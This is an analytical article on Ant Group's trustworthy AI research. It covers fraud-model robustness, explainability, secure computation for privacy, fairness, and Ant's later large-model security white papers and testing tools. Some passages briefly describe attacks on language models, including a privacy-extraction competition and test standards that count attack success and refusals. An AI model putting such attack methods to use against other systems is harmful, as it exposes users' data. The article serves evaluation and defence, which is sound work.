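# Ant Group's trustworthy AI research

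## What Ant Group means by trustworthy AI

Ant Group is a Chinese financial technology company based in Hangzhou. It grew out of Alipay, a payment service started in 2004, and also provides credit, insurance and wealth management to consumers and small businesses, according to the World Economic Forum's company profile, *Ant Group Co., Ltd*. "Trustworthy AI" (可信AI) is Ant's name for AI that is robust, explainable, protective of privacy and fair, as well as accurate. The research developed around risk control, the systems a financial company uses to detect fraud, account theft and bad credit.

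Risk control mostly means making predictions quickly. When a customer sends money, a model estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent, and the system lets it through, asks for more proof of identity or blocks it. When a customer applies for a loan, a model estimates the chance of default. In a 2022 speech reported in AntTech's *Intelligent Risk Control Enters the 10-Millisecond Era*, Li Junkui, president of Ant's security business group, said the company's risk-control system, IMAGE, detects risks in under 10 milliseconds. AntTech is Ant's own technology account, and its posts circulate in English as condensed summaries, so the wording is not always the speaker's. At that speed, no employee can review a payment before the system acts, so a model's mistakes affect customers directly.

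As a payment and credit company, Ant Group met several problems with AI before most other users did. One is that fraud rings change their behaviour once a model has learned to recognise them. In a catalogue of 51 topics for research proposals, Ant Group (2021) asked for ways to model the contest between organised online crime and risk control as a dynamic game, and to find patterns in how fraud rings change. It also wanted models for credit and anti-money-laundering work that could explain their outputs in text a user can follow. Another problem is that a lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so its past decisions shape the data used to train its next model. The catalogue called for causal methods to remove the resulting bias.

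Pooling more data can help detect fraud, but it conflicts with privacy because payment and loan records are highly sensitive. According to the catalogue, data collection on phones was shrinking towards a minimum while criminals kept tampering with device identities. Zhou, Chen and colleagues at Ant and Zhejiang University point out in *FinBrain 2.0* (2022), a review of AI in finance, that the records that might expose a fraud are also scattered across institutions.

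### The four properties

Robustness means that a model keeps its performance when the data are noisy, when they change over time, or when an adversary manipulates them. Zhou and colleagues use the word only for resistance to malicious attacks. Wang Weiqiang, director of Ant's Large-Scale Security Machine Intelligence Department, also included noise and gradual change in his 2022 account, which AntTech's *Advancing Trustworthy AI to Industrial-Scale Applications* summarises.

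Robustness concerns how far a model's accuracy, measured on one fixed sample, falls when the data changes or someone deliberately changes it. For example, the owner of a phone linked to fraud may alter its identifiers so that it looks new to a risk-control system. A model that relies on those identifiers may catch nearly every fraud in last month's records but miss most of this month's. Zhou and colleagues describe a well-known demonstration in which a little noise, hard to see with the naked eye, leads a trained network to label a picture of a panda a gibbon with 99% confidence. In *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (2021), He Wei reported that Ant was using AI to simulate intrusions into its own systems and so strengthen fraud detection on Alipay, as described by Qi Yuan, then a vice-president and chief AI scientist at the company.

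Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a model reached a decision. Lenders commonly use logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up weighted factors, such as past repayment, and turns the total into a probability of default. When a lender refuses a loan, it can see from the weights which factor counted against the applicant. Deep neural networks often predict better, but they combine factors through many layers, so nobody can read the reason for a decision from the weights in the same way. Zhou and colleagues attribute the continued use of logistic regression and decision trees in finance partly to their explainability and partly to regulators' requirements.

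Explainability means being able to give the reasons for a decision, whereas transparency, in the ordinary sense, means that a company discloses how it operates. A lender could give every refused applicant a correct reason without publishing its refusal rates, data sources or tests, or publish all of that without being able to explain any refusal.

Privacy protection means training and using models without exposing the personal data they draw on. If Alipay and a bank each hold half the evidence of a fraud, they may want to build a joint model without showing each other their customers' records. Secure computation, a family of cryptographic methods, lets them do this. Data security is the narrower task of keeping intruders away from stored data. A company can keep intruders out and still fail to protect privacy, because the model itself may leak personal data. Zhou and colleagues warn that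 an attacker can reconstruct fingerprints and faces from the numerical features a model produces, without breaking into the database. Authorised staff can also use well-guarded data in ways the customer never agreed to. China has a separate law for each, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and AntTech lists both among the pressures on Ant.

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a model treats groups of people. For example, two shopkeepers may be equally likely to repay a loan, but one belongs to a group that rarely got loans in the past. Because the model has few repayment records from that group, it may score its members too low. If the lender then refuses them loans, it never collects the records that would correct the error.

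Fairness is also the property with the weakest definition. Zhou and colleagues write that fairness means AI "treats all users fairly", which is circular, and they later concede that its precise definition remains somewhat ambiguous. They also pair fairness with inclusiveness, by which they mean reaching customers about whom little information exists, such as small firms. The pairing suits a company that wants to lend more widely, but a lender can serve millions of new borrowers and still refuse one group more often than that group's repayment record justifies. Fairness is in none of the 51 topic titles in Ant's 2021 catalogue, though it appears in a line under a topic on economics and multi-agent systems. This suggests that fairness was a lower priority, but one catalogue is weak evidence.

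### Where the list came from

Ant did not invent these headings. The conference page *Invited Talk by Yuan (Alan) Qi (Ant Financial)* (2019) lists Qi as a speaker at a workshop on robust AI in financial services whose title also named fairness, explainability and privacy. AntTech's *Trustworthy AI in the Digital Economy* says Ant made its own four-part architecture public in June 2020. A news article, 环球网's *Gartner发布金融领域AI影响力雷达,蚂蚁、谷歌、微软等成为全球代表厂商* (2023), dates the start of the work to 2015. That date is plausible for the fraud research, but the article is probably applying a later label to it, since it also says the four-part framework took shape gradually.

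The term gained official weight in July 2021 with the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by CAICT and JD Explore Academy. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank under the industry ministry, and JD Explore Academy is a research unit of the e-commerce company JD. The white paper's preface quotes Xi Jinping's 2018 call for AI that is secure, reliable and controllable, and presents trustworthy AI as a way to put such principles into engineering practice. In MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021), Matt Sheehan found that the white paper's five characteristics of trustworthy AI matched a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and were also close to the OECD's definition. Sheehan thought the emphasis on testing was more promising than the principles.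 CAICT had already started a programme in April 2021 to evaluate companies' AI products.

The white paper's five characteristics were based on a shorter technical list. According to He Wei, Tao Dacheng, the director of JD Explore Academy, told the 2021 World Artificial Intelligence Conference that reliable AI meant stability, explainability, privacy protection and fairness, and that the first task was to find ways to quantify them. In *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (2023), Wang Yuntao of CAICT credits Tao with one-line definitions of the four. These are nearly identical to the definitions that Zhou and colleagues published in 2022, so either one group took the wording from the other or both drew on a common text. Ant's list is best read as a shared Chinese industry formula that Ant adopted early.

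*FinBrain 2.0* turned the formula into a framework for finance. The bottom layer is financial data, the middle layer holds algorithms that should meet the four conditions, and the top layer is the business, including payments, credit and investment advice. Experience from the business feeds back into the data and the models. The general idea is to move from "performance-driven AI to trust-driven AI".

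Zhou and colleagues wrote that finance was "still a long way from having a truly trustworthy AI", that the path to implementation was unclear, and that most privacy research could not yet meet the sector's combined demands for security, versatility, accuracy and speed. The four properties can also help or hinder one another. Zhou and colleagues cited evidence that models trained for robustness become easier to interpret, but also that adversarial training, in which a model practises on manipulated examples, widens the gaps in performance between groups even when the data are balanced. A team that makes a fraud model more robust may thus make it less fair without noticing. All five authors worked at Ant or at a university with a joint research centre with Ant, so their admission that finance was far from trustworthy AI deserves more weight than the paper's optimistic passages.

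In a 2022 account, Wang Weiqiang also gives a motive for each of the four headings, which he derives from business need, regulation and corporate responsibility. He presents robustness and explainability mainly as working requirements, because a small drift in the data can do harm when the targets are valuable, and complex models are hard for people to work with. He presents privacy and fairness as matters of law and ethics, and Ant says it should build them in before there is market demand for them. Ant has a more immediate financial reason to fix a broken fraud model, which loses money at once, than an unfair credit model, which may cost it nothing for years.

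Other lists are longer. China's national AI ethics norms of September 2021, reprinted in Sun Yat-sen University's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2024), set six basic requirements. *Trustworthy AI*, a review for practitioners, covers eight aspects.

| Source | Its list | Difference from Ant's four |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT and JD Explore Academy | Reliability and control; transparency and explainability; data protection; clear responsibility; diversity and inclusiveness | Adds control, transparency and responsibility |
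| Zhou and colleagues | Interpretability; fairness and inclusiveness; robustness and security; privacy protection | Adds inclusiveness; treats responsibility and transparency as results |
| Ethics norms, from Sun Yat-sen University | Human well-being; fairness and justice; privacy and security; control and trustworthiness; responsibility; ethical literacy | Adds well-being, control, responsibility and literacy; has no heading for explainability |
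| *Trustworthy AI* | Robustness; generalization; explainability; transparency; reproducibility; fairness; privacy; accountability | Adds generalization, transparency, reproducibility and accountability |

Even a list of eight attributes is short. In *可信人工智能系统的质量属性与实践*, 李, 刘 and colleagues at Nanjing University examined 34 earlier reviews and identified 21 attributes relevant to trustworthiness.

A decent argument for a short list is that engineers can try to measure each item on it, but the list leaves out accountability. Testing a model can't establish who answers for a wrongly frozen account, because that depends on the company, its contracts and its regulator. The CAICT framework that Wang Yuntao presents addresses accountability through system logs, feedback channels and a mechanism for compensation. Zhou and colleagues instead expect responsibility and transparency to follow gradually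 once a system scores well on the four items. Their account includes no mechanism that I can see for bringing this about, and a model could do well on all four while nobody compensates the customer.

### Who does the work

Two of the people who represent the programme in public are Wang Weiqiang, on the security side, and Zhou Jun. Zhou is the first author of *FinBrain 2.0* and was general manager of Ant's Financial Machine Intelligence Department when AntTech reported his keynote. Wei Tao, an Ant vice-president, represents the data-security side. He and Ren Kui of Zhejiang University co-directed a laboratory for data security and privacy protection within a joint centre that the university and Ant set up in 2019. In December 2020 the laboratory issued a white paper of nearly 60,000 words on threats to AI models, their data and the systems that host them (Zhejiang University, 2020).

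A group of security laboratories at Ant works on trustworthy AI, system security and data security. AntTech's *Trusted AI Research at Ant Group* credits them with ten papers at leading conferences in half a year, written with Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. There is little record of Tianji Lab, one of the names associated with this research. The round-up credits the laboratories collectively, without naming Tianji Lab, and *FinBrain 2.0* lists its Ant authors' affiliation only as Ant Group. Neither source supports crediting Tianji Lab with a particular result, and neither connects the older laboratories with the AI Security Lab, the name in use today.

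The work of Morse, Ant's privacy team, is better documented. Morse and Zhejiang University's Computer Architecture Lab won the attack track of a 2024 competition on language model privacy. Their method for extracting private data succeeded 23.3% of the time against the model the organisers supplied. AntTech's *Ant Group's Morse & ARCLab Wins Both Attack and Defense Tracks* also reports that a bank has used Morse's protective technology to identify farmers eligible for loans.

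### The patent ranking

Ant says its security laboratories ranked first in the world for AI safety patents in 2021, and AntTech repeats the claim. According to 环球网, IPR Daily, an intellectual-property publication, ranked Ant first two years running in a category called "key technologies for safe and trustworthy AI". The article does not give totals, define the category or specify whether the ranking counts applications or granted patents.

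A high patent count shows that a company has spent money and legal effort on a field over some time, but it also reflects filing policy. Several topics in Ant's 2021 catalogue, including privacy audits of software and zero-knowledge proofs, had a target of five patent applications and one top-tier paper. A company that asks for patents at that rate will climb a ranking whatever the quality of the inventions. The count also doesn't show whether a patented method runs in a live product, works better than competitors' unpatented methods, or reduces fraud and wrongful refusals for Alipay's customers.

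## How the four properties were applied to financial models

Ant's research papers are better evidence than its patent count because they describe how a method works and how it performed. But most of the data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

### Explainability

When a model flags a payment, an investigator wants to know what in the account's history led to the flag. *Modeling Users' Behavior Sequences with Hierarchical Explainable Network for Cross-domain Fraud Detection* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network designed to show this. The hierarchical explainable network (HEN) takes a sequence of up to ten events, such as registering, signing in and paying, and estimates the probability that the latest payment uses a stolen card. Five of the seven authors listed Alipay as an affiliation, and the team first presented the work at a conference in 2020.

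Each event has 56 fields, including the IP address and the bank that issued the card. HEN turns each field into a list of 16 numbers, v, and gives it a weight, w. The weights within an event are positive and add up to one. HEN then summarises the event as:

event = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₅₆v₅₆) + (v₁v₂ + v₁v₃ + … + v₅₅v₅₆)

The second bracket multiplies every pair of fields, so the model can learn when two details matter more in combination. Another set of weights combines the past events into a summary of the account's history. Further layers turn the history and the current payment into a score. A simpler linear part adds or subtracts a fixed amount for particular values in the current payment, such as a bank's name.

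An investigator can read the weights to see which events and fields counted most. Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which the model put the probability of fraud at 0.97. The user had registered an account and then attempted four payments. One part of the model gave the most weight to the card fields. Straight after registering, the user had entered a card from a number range already linked to five frauds, and later changed the expiry date, apparently to make the card look new. Another part gave the most weight to the items and the results. The user had tried to buy the same thing four times and failed an extra identity check each time.

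That summary is useful, but the formula suggests that the weights may not fully explain the decision. They apply only to the first bracket, so a pair of fields in the second can change the score without showing up in any weight. A past event's weight depends only on the history, so it stays the same whichever payment the model is judging. A high weight also doesn't show whether the event raised or lowered the score, which depends on later layers.

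One could test the weights by deleting the highest-weighted event and checking whether this changes the score more than deleting another event does. Zhu and colleagues report no such test. Their evidence for explainability is the single case and a table of risky values that the linear part learned. The weights look like good leads for an investigator, but they are a poor basis for telling a customer why a payment failed.

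On ten weeks of 2019 data from a cross-border e-commerce company, HEN outperformed four other models in each of four countries. Providing explanations did not make it less accurate in this comparison.

A more recent paper, *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), presents a system that works backwards from a series of fraudulent attempts to the goals that would explain them. The system scores each attempt with a sum of separate terms, so an investigator can see what each term contributed. The researchers tested it on data from Ant International, the group's overseas payments business, and also used it to generate artificial fraud sequences for training detectors. It can help reconstruct a fraud, but it doesn't explain why a detector blocked a particular customer.

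### Robustness

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), a research agenda from outside Ant, separates natural drift in fraud data, caused by changes in the business, from adversarial drift, caused by criminals trying to avoid detection. Fraudsters also retry old methods from time to time to see whether the system still catches them, so a model that forgets them becomes vulnerable again.

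In the HEN experiments, natural differences between countries' data greatly reduced model performance. Zhu and colleagues scored their models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, counting only performance at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. A model trained in one country and used unchanged in another scored 0.57 on average. A model trained on the second country's own data scored 0.89, and one trained on both countries' data, with separate parts of the network for shared and local patterns, scored 0.92.

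The closest thing to a field test for adversarial drift is in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a fraud model with about 7 billion parameters, built at Ant International. The model combines the histories of the user, card and device with the payment details and a map of links between users. As one example of the fraud the model has to detect, the paper describes a fraudster who changed the card after a rejection but kept the device and IP address. After another rejection, the fraudster changed both card and device, and the third attempt succeeded 120 seconds after the first.

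From June to October 2026 the company randomly divided 30% of the platform's payments among the new model and two existing ones. For the first eight weeks the models scored card payments but weren't used to act on them, and the researchers later checked how much confirmed fraud was in the 0.5% of payments that each model scored as riskiest. After that, each model selected 0.5% of payments for action, and the researchers compared chargebacks, which are payments reversed after a cardholder disputes them.

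| Model | Fraud found in the riskiest 0.5% | Chargeback rate when making decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, refitted periodically | 7.39% | Baseline |
| Earlier neural network | 16.52% | 12.66% lower |
| Antom 3-in-1 Transformer | 29.79% | 28.28% lower |

The headline result is a larger reduction, with an overall loss rate 37.88% lower than with the decision trees across all the payment businesses evaluated. The card-payment figure is easier to interpret because Han and colleagues describe that test in more detail. It falls only slightly, to 26.09%, when they adjust for transaction dates.

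This is good evidence that the new model was better during those months, but weaker evidence that it is robust. The new model handled about 30% of the payments in the test, or roughly 9% of all payments on the platform, so fraud rings had less opportunity to learn its weaknesses than they would after a full launch. The researchers stopped collecting financial outcomes on October 25, eleven days after the test ended, although cardholders can dispute a payment months later. The cut-off was the same for all three models, so it probably distorts the comparison between them less than it distorts the absolute losses. Han and colleagues withhold the detailed architecture and training set-up, partly for competitive reasons.

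Research elsewhere is not far ahead. The 2021 agenda listed adversarial robustness for tabular data, the rows and columns typical of finance, as an open problem. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) still found limited evidence on how to build or test it in credit models, and warned that a defence against one kind of attack may fail when attackers adapt. In *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of financial AI, Zeng and colleagues sort attacks into 17 types, from poisoned training data to deepfakes that defeat identity checks. They note that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks, and that private data and systems make results hard to reproduce. The Antom test used live payments instead of a simplified benchmark, but its results are also hard to reproduce because its data and systems are private.

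Ant researchers have also used the mathematics of adversarial attacks for protection. *Watermark Vaccine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which two Ant researchers co-wrote, presents a method to stop neural networks from erasing visible watermarks on copyrighted pictures. Before the watermark is added, the method changes each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, too little for a person to notice. It chooses the changes in 50 small steps, each guided by how the removal network responds. One version makes the network ruin the picture, and the other makes it leave the watermark in place. The principle is the same as in the panda picture that a network labels a gibbon, but here the picture's owner uses the attack.

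### Privacy protection

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *When Homomorphic Encryption Marries Secret Sharing*, proposed a way to train one fraud model on an online merchant's data about how often customers visit its site and Ant's data about how they pay, without merging the two datasets. Their method, CAESAR, combines homomorphic encryption and secret sharing. Eight of the ten authors worked at Ant.

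Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking parts that reveal nothing separately. Suppose that all arithmetic is modulo 100, meaning that only the last two digits count. Ant splits 37 into 90 and 47, which add up to 137, or 37. The merchant splits 25 into 60 and 65, which add up to 125, or 25. Ant keeps 90 and receives 60, and the merchant keeps 65 and receives 47. Each then adds the shares it holds:

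- Ant: 90 + 60 = 150, which becomes 50.
- The merchant: 47 + 65 = 112, which becomes 12.

Adding 50 and 12 gives 62, which is also the sum of 37 and 25. Neither company needed to see the other's number to compute its share of the answer. In an example this small, either company could work out the other's number from the total, but a real model combines far too many numbers for that to be easy. CAESAR uses the same method with a modulus of 2⁶⁴.

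Multiplication is harder, because each company's shares must be multiplied by the other's. Standard methods can do this, but they are slow on data like Ant's. In the table Chen and colleagues used, only about 0.02% of the entries were filled, or roughly 20 per transaction. Secret sharing replaces the empty entries with random numbers too, so the companies have to send each other a full table.

CAESAR therefore uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers. For example, if the merchant holds a data value of 3 and Ant holds 5 as its share of a model weight, Ant encrypts the 5 and sends it to the merchant. The merchant multiplies it by 3 without being able to read it, subtracts a random number, say 90, and sends the result back. Ant decrypts it and gets 15 − 90 = −75, which is 25 modulo 100. The merchant keeps the 90. The two now hold shares of the product, since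 25 + 90 = 115, which is 15 modulo 100. Because the merchant's table never leaves its own computers, the merchant can skip the empty entries.

The full training procedure repeats these operations:

1. The companies match the records they have in common with a separate private matching method.
2. Each splits its initial model weights and gives one share to the other.
3. They calculate shares of the model's prediction for a batch of transactions. Logistic regression normally needs an exponential function here, which is awkward to encrypt, so CAESAR replaces it with a cubic polynomial.
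4. They compare the predictions with the known outcomes and update their shares of the weights.
5. After the last batch they exchange shares, and each recovers the weights for its own data.

Chen and colleagues tested CAESAR on 1,236,681 real transactions, of which 28,112 were risky. Ant had 30,100 features and the merchant had 70,100. With the threshold set so that 90% of flagged transactions were risky, a model using only Ant's data caught 26.35% of the risky ones, while the joint model using both companies' data caught 35.98%. SecureML, an earlier method based on secret sharing, reached the same accuracy but needed 1,005 hours for one pass through the data, compared with 7.72 hours for CAESAR.

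That 130-fold speed-up was measured with large batches on a slow connection of 10 megabits per second. With smaller batches, the speed-up was about 40-fold on the same connection and 13-fold at 40 megabits per second, so companies with a fast connection would gain less. The companies could not pool their data to train an ordinary model for comparison, so the accuracy lost to the polynomial is unknown.

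The security proof assumes that both companies are "semi-honest": they follow the procedure but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. It does not cover a company that departs from the procedure, for instance by sending false values, or what the finished model might reveal about the people in its training data.

In July 2022, Ant open-sourced SecretFlow (隐语), a framework that includes secret sharing, homomorphic encryption and related methods. A cloud version for large language models followed in 2024. Outside experts can inspect SecretFlow's code but not Ant's fraud models, although the code alone doesn't show how Ant and a given partner use it.

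Cryptography also does not settle whether the companies should be using the data at all. In January 2018, Alipay users who opened their annual spending statement found a small, pre-ticked box that signed them up to the terms of Sesame Credit, Ant's credit-scoring service. Sesame Credit apologised, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned the companies and told them to correct the practice. CAESAR would have hidden those users' records from every partner just as well, even though the users had not made a real choice. Privacy protection in Ant's technical sense limits who sees the data, but a company also needs users' consent to use the data for a given purpose.

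### Fairness

Ant has said that it measures fairness in search, marketing, security and credit, but it does not appear to have published disparity figures for any of them. Such figures are not exotic. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023), a study from outside Ant, compares groups of borrowers on three measures:

- Independence compares how often the model gives each group a favourable prediction.
- Separation makes that comparison among people who turned out to have the same repayment record.
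- Sufficiency compares how often people repay after receiving the same prediction.

The baseline model's gaps between married and divorced applicants were 0.082, 0.066 and 0.023, all within the limits the researchers had set. The gaps were smallest for gender. A table of such gaps would let outsiders see whether one of Ant's models had a problem, and how large it was.

Ant's data in the CAESAR experiment included users' ages, but Chen and colleagues report accuracy only for all transactions together, not by age group. In the HEN table of risky values, 76 of the 108 payments made with one bank's cards were fraudulent. The other 32 were legitimate, but the customers who made them also carried the bank's high-risk mark. If a bank mainly serves migrants or people in one region, such a mark could disadvantage a whole group even if the model doesn't use a protected characteristic.

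Errors are normally hard to measure by group because a company that blocks a payment or refuses a loan never learns what would have happened otherwise. The first stage of the Antom test largely avoided this problem because the three models scored payments without acting on them, and the outcomes came in later. Ant International could use those records to compare false alarms across groups of customers. Han and colleagues instead break down their results by merchant and business.

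Better models probably won't remove the problem by themselves. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a study by Fuster and colleagues that found machine-learning credit scores were more accurate on average than traditional ones but had larger racial disparities. The review also describes unequal access to recourse, the ability to turn a refusal into an approval. Two applicants may receive equally correct explanations, but the one with less income and more debt will find it harder to act on them.

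### Conflicts between the properties

Some evidence supports the objection that a more robust model may be less fair. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), Xu and colleagues found that adversarial training can create serious disparities in accuracy and robustness between classes of data. These classes are the categories a model learns to tell apart, such as cats and cars, so the result does not directly show harm to groups of people. In a fraud model, the classes would be fraudulent and legitimate payments, and a similar effect could mean that the model resists attacks better but blocks more honest customers.

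Researchers can separately test whether the harm falls more heavily on some groups. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) reports error rates for black and white people on standard datasets while the models are under attack. Xu and colleagues also proposed a training method to reduce the disparities they found, so better engineering may partly resolve the conflict. *FinBrain 2.0* cites Xu and colleagues, but Ant does not seem to have published a measurement of the effect in its own models, or a rule for deciding which property should take priority.

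Privacy can conflict with explainability too. Chen and colleagues chose logistic regression partly because people can interpret it. But after training with CAESAR, Ant can read only the weights for its own 30,100 features. The merchant holds the other 70,100. If Ant blocks a payment because of something in the merchant's data, it can't give the customer the full reason without the merchant's help.

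## From financial models to large language models

When a fraud model scores a payment, the company can later compare the score with what happened. A large language model is harder to check because it produces text. The text can be fluent but false, and a customer may act on a false statement about a loan or a medicine before anyone notices. The model can also generate instructions for a crime. Ant had worked out its four properties mainly on models that score payments and borrowers. In 2023 and 2024, it co-wrote several white papers that adapted them to generated text.

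### The white papers

CAICT, Tsinghua University and Ant released the first of these, on trustworthy AI technology and its applications, at the World AI Conference in July 2023. It kept the old definition and added to it. According to AntTech's *2023 Trusted AI White Paper* (2023), one chapter covered robustness, explainability, fairness and privacy in industry, along with the security of data and models. Another, on large models and generated content, also covered fairness. The co-authors proposed a system for evaluating trustworthy AI and made recommendations on technology, industry and regulation. Li Qi, an associate professor at Tsinghua, said the aim was to foster companies' own motivation while supporting outside regulation.

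Ant was also a main contributor to *大模型可信赖研究报告* (December 2023), a report on the trustworthiness of large models from CAICT and the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Its preface lists privacy leaks, bias, security holes, attacks and misuse among the main risks. AntTech's *Ensuring Trustworthy and Secure AI* (2023) reports that Ant described its approach at a forum that year as a set of controls on a model's data, training and use.

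The definition changed in July 2024, when Tsinghua, Zhongguancun Laboratory, Ant and others published a white paper on large model security practice. AntTech's *2024 Large Model Security Practice Whitepaper Unveiled at the World AI Conference* (2024) gives its three main headings:

- Security means protecting data, models, systems, content, cognition and ethics.
- Reliability means that outputs are consistent, accurate and truthful.
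- Controllability means that people can understand the model and intervene.

The four old properties moved down a level. They became qualities that the three headings should strengthen, together with a fifth, value alignment.

The new headings match the three terms in Xi Jinping's 2018 call for secure, reliable and controllable AI. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) recounts that China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 also used them, but added fairness. Security engineers use these words anyway, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, a financial company has an obvious reason to describe its work in the state's vocabulary, and Ant had already treated fairness, the one term missing from its headings, as a lower priority.

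The co-authors recommended a division of labour among government regulation, companies' self-discipline, testing, training of specialists and support for the wider industry. Li Qi said the field was still in its infancy, with many companies adapting what they knew from older kinds of security work. In January 2026, in the preface to the 2025 edition of *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT described defences for AI as still exploratory and said that testing was becoming harder.

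A second white paper in 2024, co-written by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security and Ant Security Lab, covered how to assess the security of generative models. AntTech's *2024 Generative Large Model Security Assessment White Paper* (2024) describes it as a review of risks, ethical concerns and evaluation methods, meant to guide research, industry and policy.

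In September 2024, CAICT and Ant published a framework for demanding fields such as finance and healthcare. Its four aims were professionalism, controllability, authenticity and security. The main recommendation was to apply specific safeguards at each stage of developing and using a model. Wang Aihua, CAICT's deputy chief engineer, called the framework an initial exploration, according to AntTech's *Large Model Industry Trustworthy Application Framework Research Report* (2024).

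Three of those four aims had already appeared in an article by Ant's research institute. In *生成式AI在金融行业应用的现状、挑战与建议*, Li, Gong and Tang (2024) wrote that generative AI in finance still needed to improve in controllability, professionalism and security. They described ways to improve it by connecting models to extra knowledge, tools and data, and recommended more computing capacity and shared industry datasets. The September framework therefore reads partly as a list of the defects that kept banks from using the technology. That makes it practical, but such a list can easily omit defects that don't deter banks, such as worse answers for one group of customers.

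### What happened to the four properties

The definitions suggest roughly this correspondence:

| Ant's earlier term | Nearest term in 2024 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, assumed alongside the four | Reliability, authenticity, professionalism | Truthfulness became a goal in its own right |
| Robustness | Security and reliability | Attackers now try to obtain forbidden text as well as to avoid detection |
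| Explainability | Controllability | The emphasis moved from giving reasons to understanding and intervening |
| Privacy protection | Security | Personal data became one of several things to protect |
| Fairness | No main heading | It remained a quality beneath the headings |

Fairness declined the most as a research topic. AntTech's *2024 Security and Trusted AI Research Highlights* summarises 16 papers, and none of the titles or summaries mentions fairness. Privacy received much more attention, including in Nimbus, which applies secure computation to language models at 2.7 to 4.7 times the speed of earlier methods. Several papers address robustness, including one on Alchemy, a method for adversarial training when the original data are no longer available. AntTech chose the papers, so the list reflects what Ant wanted to show as well as what its researchers worked on.

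Explainability also became less prominent, though the change is less clear. The closest work to it among the 16 papers is RACONTEUR, a language model that explains computer commands to security staff but doesn't explain its own decisions. Controllability is a poor substitute for explainability when a customer wants a reason, because an operator can stop or overrule a model without knowing why it gave an answer.

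Ant contributed to a report with a longer list of attributes, *AI 可信度分析* (2024), by CSA Greater China, the regional branch of a cloud security industry association. Wang Weiqiang was one of the report's experts. The report divides trustworthiness into nine attributes. Five are technical: accuracy, reliability, security, robustness and explainability. The other four are social: privacy, legal compliance, fairness, and ethics and social impact. The report uses credit scoring as its example of fairness and suggests measuring differences between groups.

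CSA Greater China defines trustworthiness as the degree to which AI wins users' trust and acceptance. This definition is weak because people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Users may trust a language model whose answers are confident but false more than one whose answers express uncertainty. The attributes partly address this weakness, since a tester can measure accuracy without asking users how they feel.

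### Testing platforms and Ant Tianjian

Ant Group, CAICT and Tsinghua launched a testing platform, called 蚁鉴 in Chinese, in September 2022. It attacks a model with adversarial examples, reports the weaknesses and helps developers strengthen the model. At launch it tested only robustness, but Ant Group planned to add more functions. Version 2.0 extended the platform to language models.

Extending the research to language models changed how testing was done. An engineer can test a fraud classifier by slightly altering a payment record and checking whether the label changes. Testing a language model requires prompts that might draw out harmful text and a person or automated system to judge the replies, and those judgments can also be wrong.

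Ant also helped write test standards for this with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others, through the World Digital Technology Academy. According to CSA Greater China, the standard for language models sorts attacks into random, blind-box, black-box and white-box. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see inside the model. Testers record how often attacks succeed and how often the model declines to answer.

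The standard also requires enough test prompts for a statistically meaningful result. If 5 of 100 attacks succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, but if 50 of 1,000 succeed, the range narrows to about 4% to 6.5%. The result applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. A model could also score perfectly by refusing every request, so a developer needs to check whether it answers harmless questions.

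Ant Tianjian (蚁天鉴) is the company's product suite for assessing and defending large models. According to AntTech, more than 20 outside institutions were using it by July 2024. Ant applied similar controls to its own financial assistant, Zhixiaobao, from training through to conversations with users, including checks that its answers were consistent. Shanghai First People's Hospital used Tianjian to protect privacy and keep generated text to medical standards. In Ganfutong, a government-services assistant, Tianjian was used to recognise users' intentions and screen for hundreds of content risks.

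The published results are hard to interpret. AntTech says the hospital system eliminated critical risks, but gives no error rate. Ganfutong's defences can reportedly handle up to 500,000 attacks at once, but that figure measures capacity, and many of those attacks could still get through. The number of customers suggests that institutions want such a product, but is weaker evidence that it works.

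Wang Weiqiang divides safety work into fast detection and slow, long-term safeguards. Screening a question before a model answers it is fast work, and operators can add a rule soon after they learn of a new attack. But screening doesn't change the model, so an attack that gets through can exploit the same weaknesses as before. Changing how the model learns or redesigning the system around it takes longer, and Ant's researchers have tried both.

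### DKCF: building checks around the model

DKCF stands for data, knowledge, collaboration and feedback. Wei Tao and colleagues, all writing about professional uses of large models, published the framework in the journal *Information Security Research* in December 2024. Zhong Zhenyu, a co-author and deputy director of Ant's Tianchen Lab, had presented it that August. AntTech's *DKCF Trustworthy Framework for Large Model Applications and AI Security Practices* (2024) summarises the four problems that Zhong described:

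- A model can't reliably tell what it knows from what it doesn't, so someone has to verify its reasoning.
- Models trained on public data lack much of the knowledge that specialists use.
- Retraining is expensive, so a model is slow to absorb changes in a field.
- A model with access to every document and tool becomes a single point of failure.

The framework deals with the first problem by breaking a task into steps that a system can check. Suppose a model has to decide whether an unusual login is an attack. The data are the login records. The knowledge is the procedure an experienced investigator would follow, such as checking the device, then the location, then what the account did next. One agent plans the steps and others carry them out. The system compares each step with the written procedure. If the location record is missing, it marks that step as a "residual", meaning a part of the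 reasoning it could not verify, and reports this to the agents so they can look for more information.

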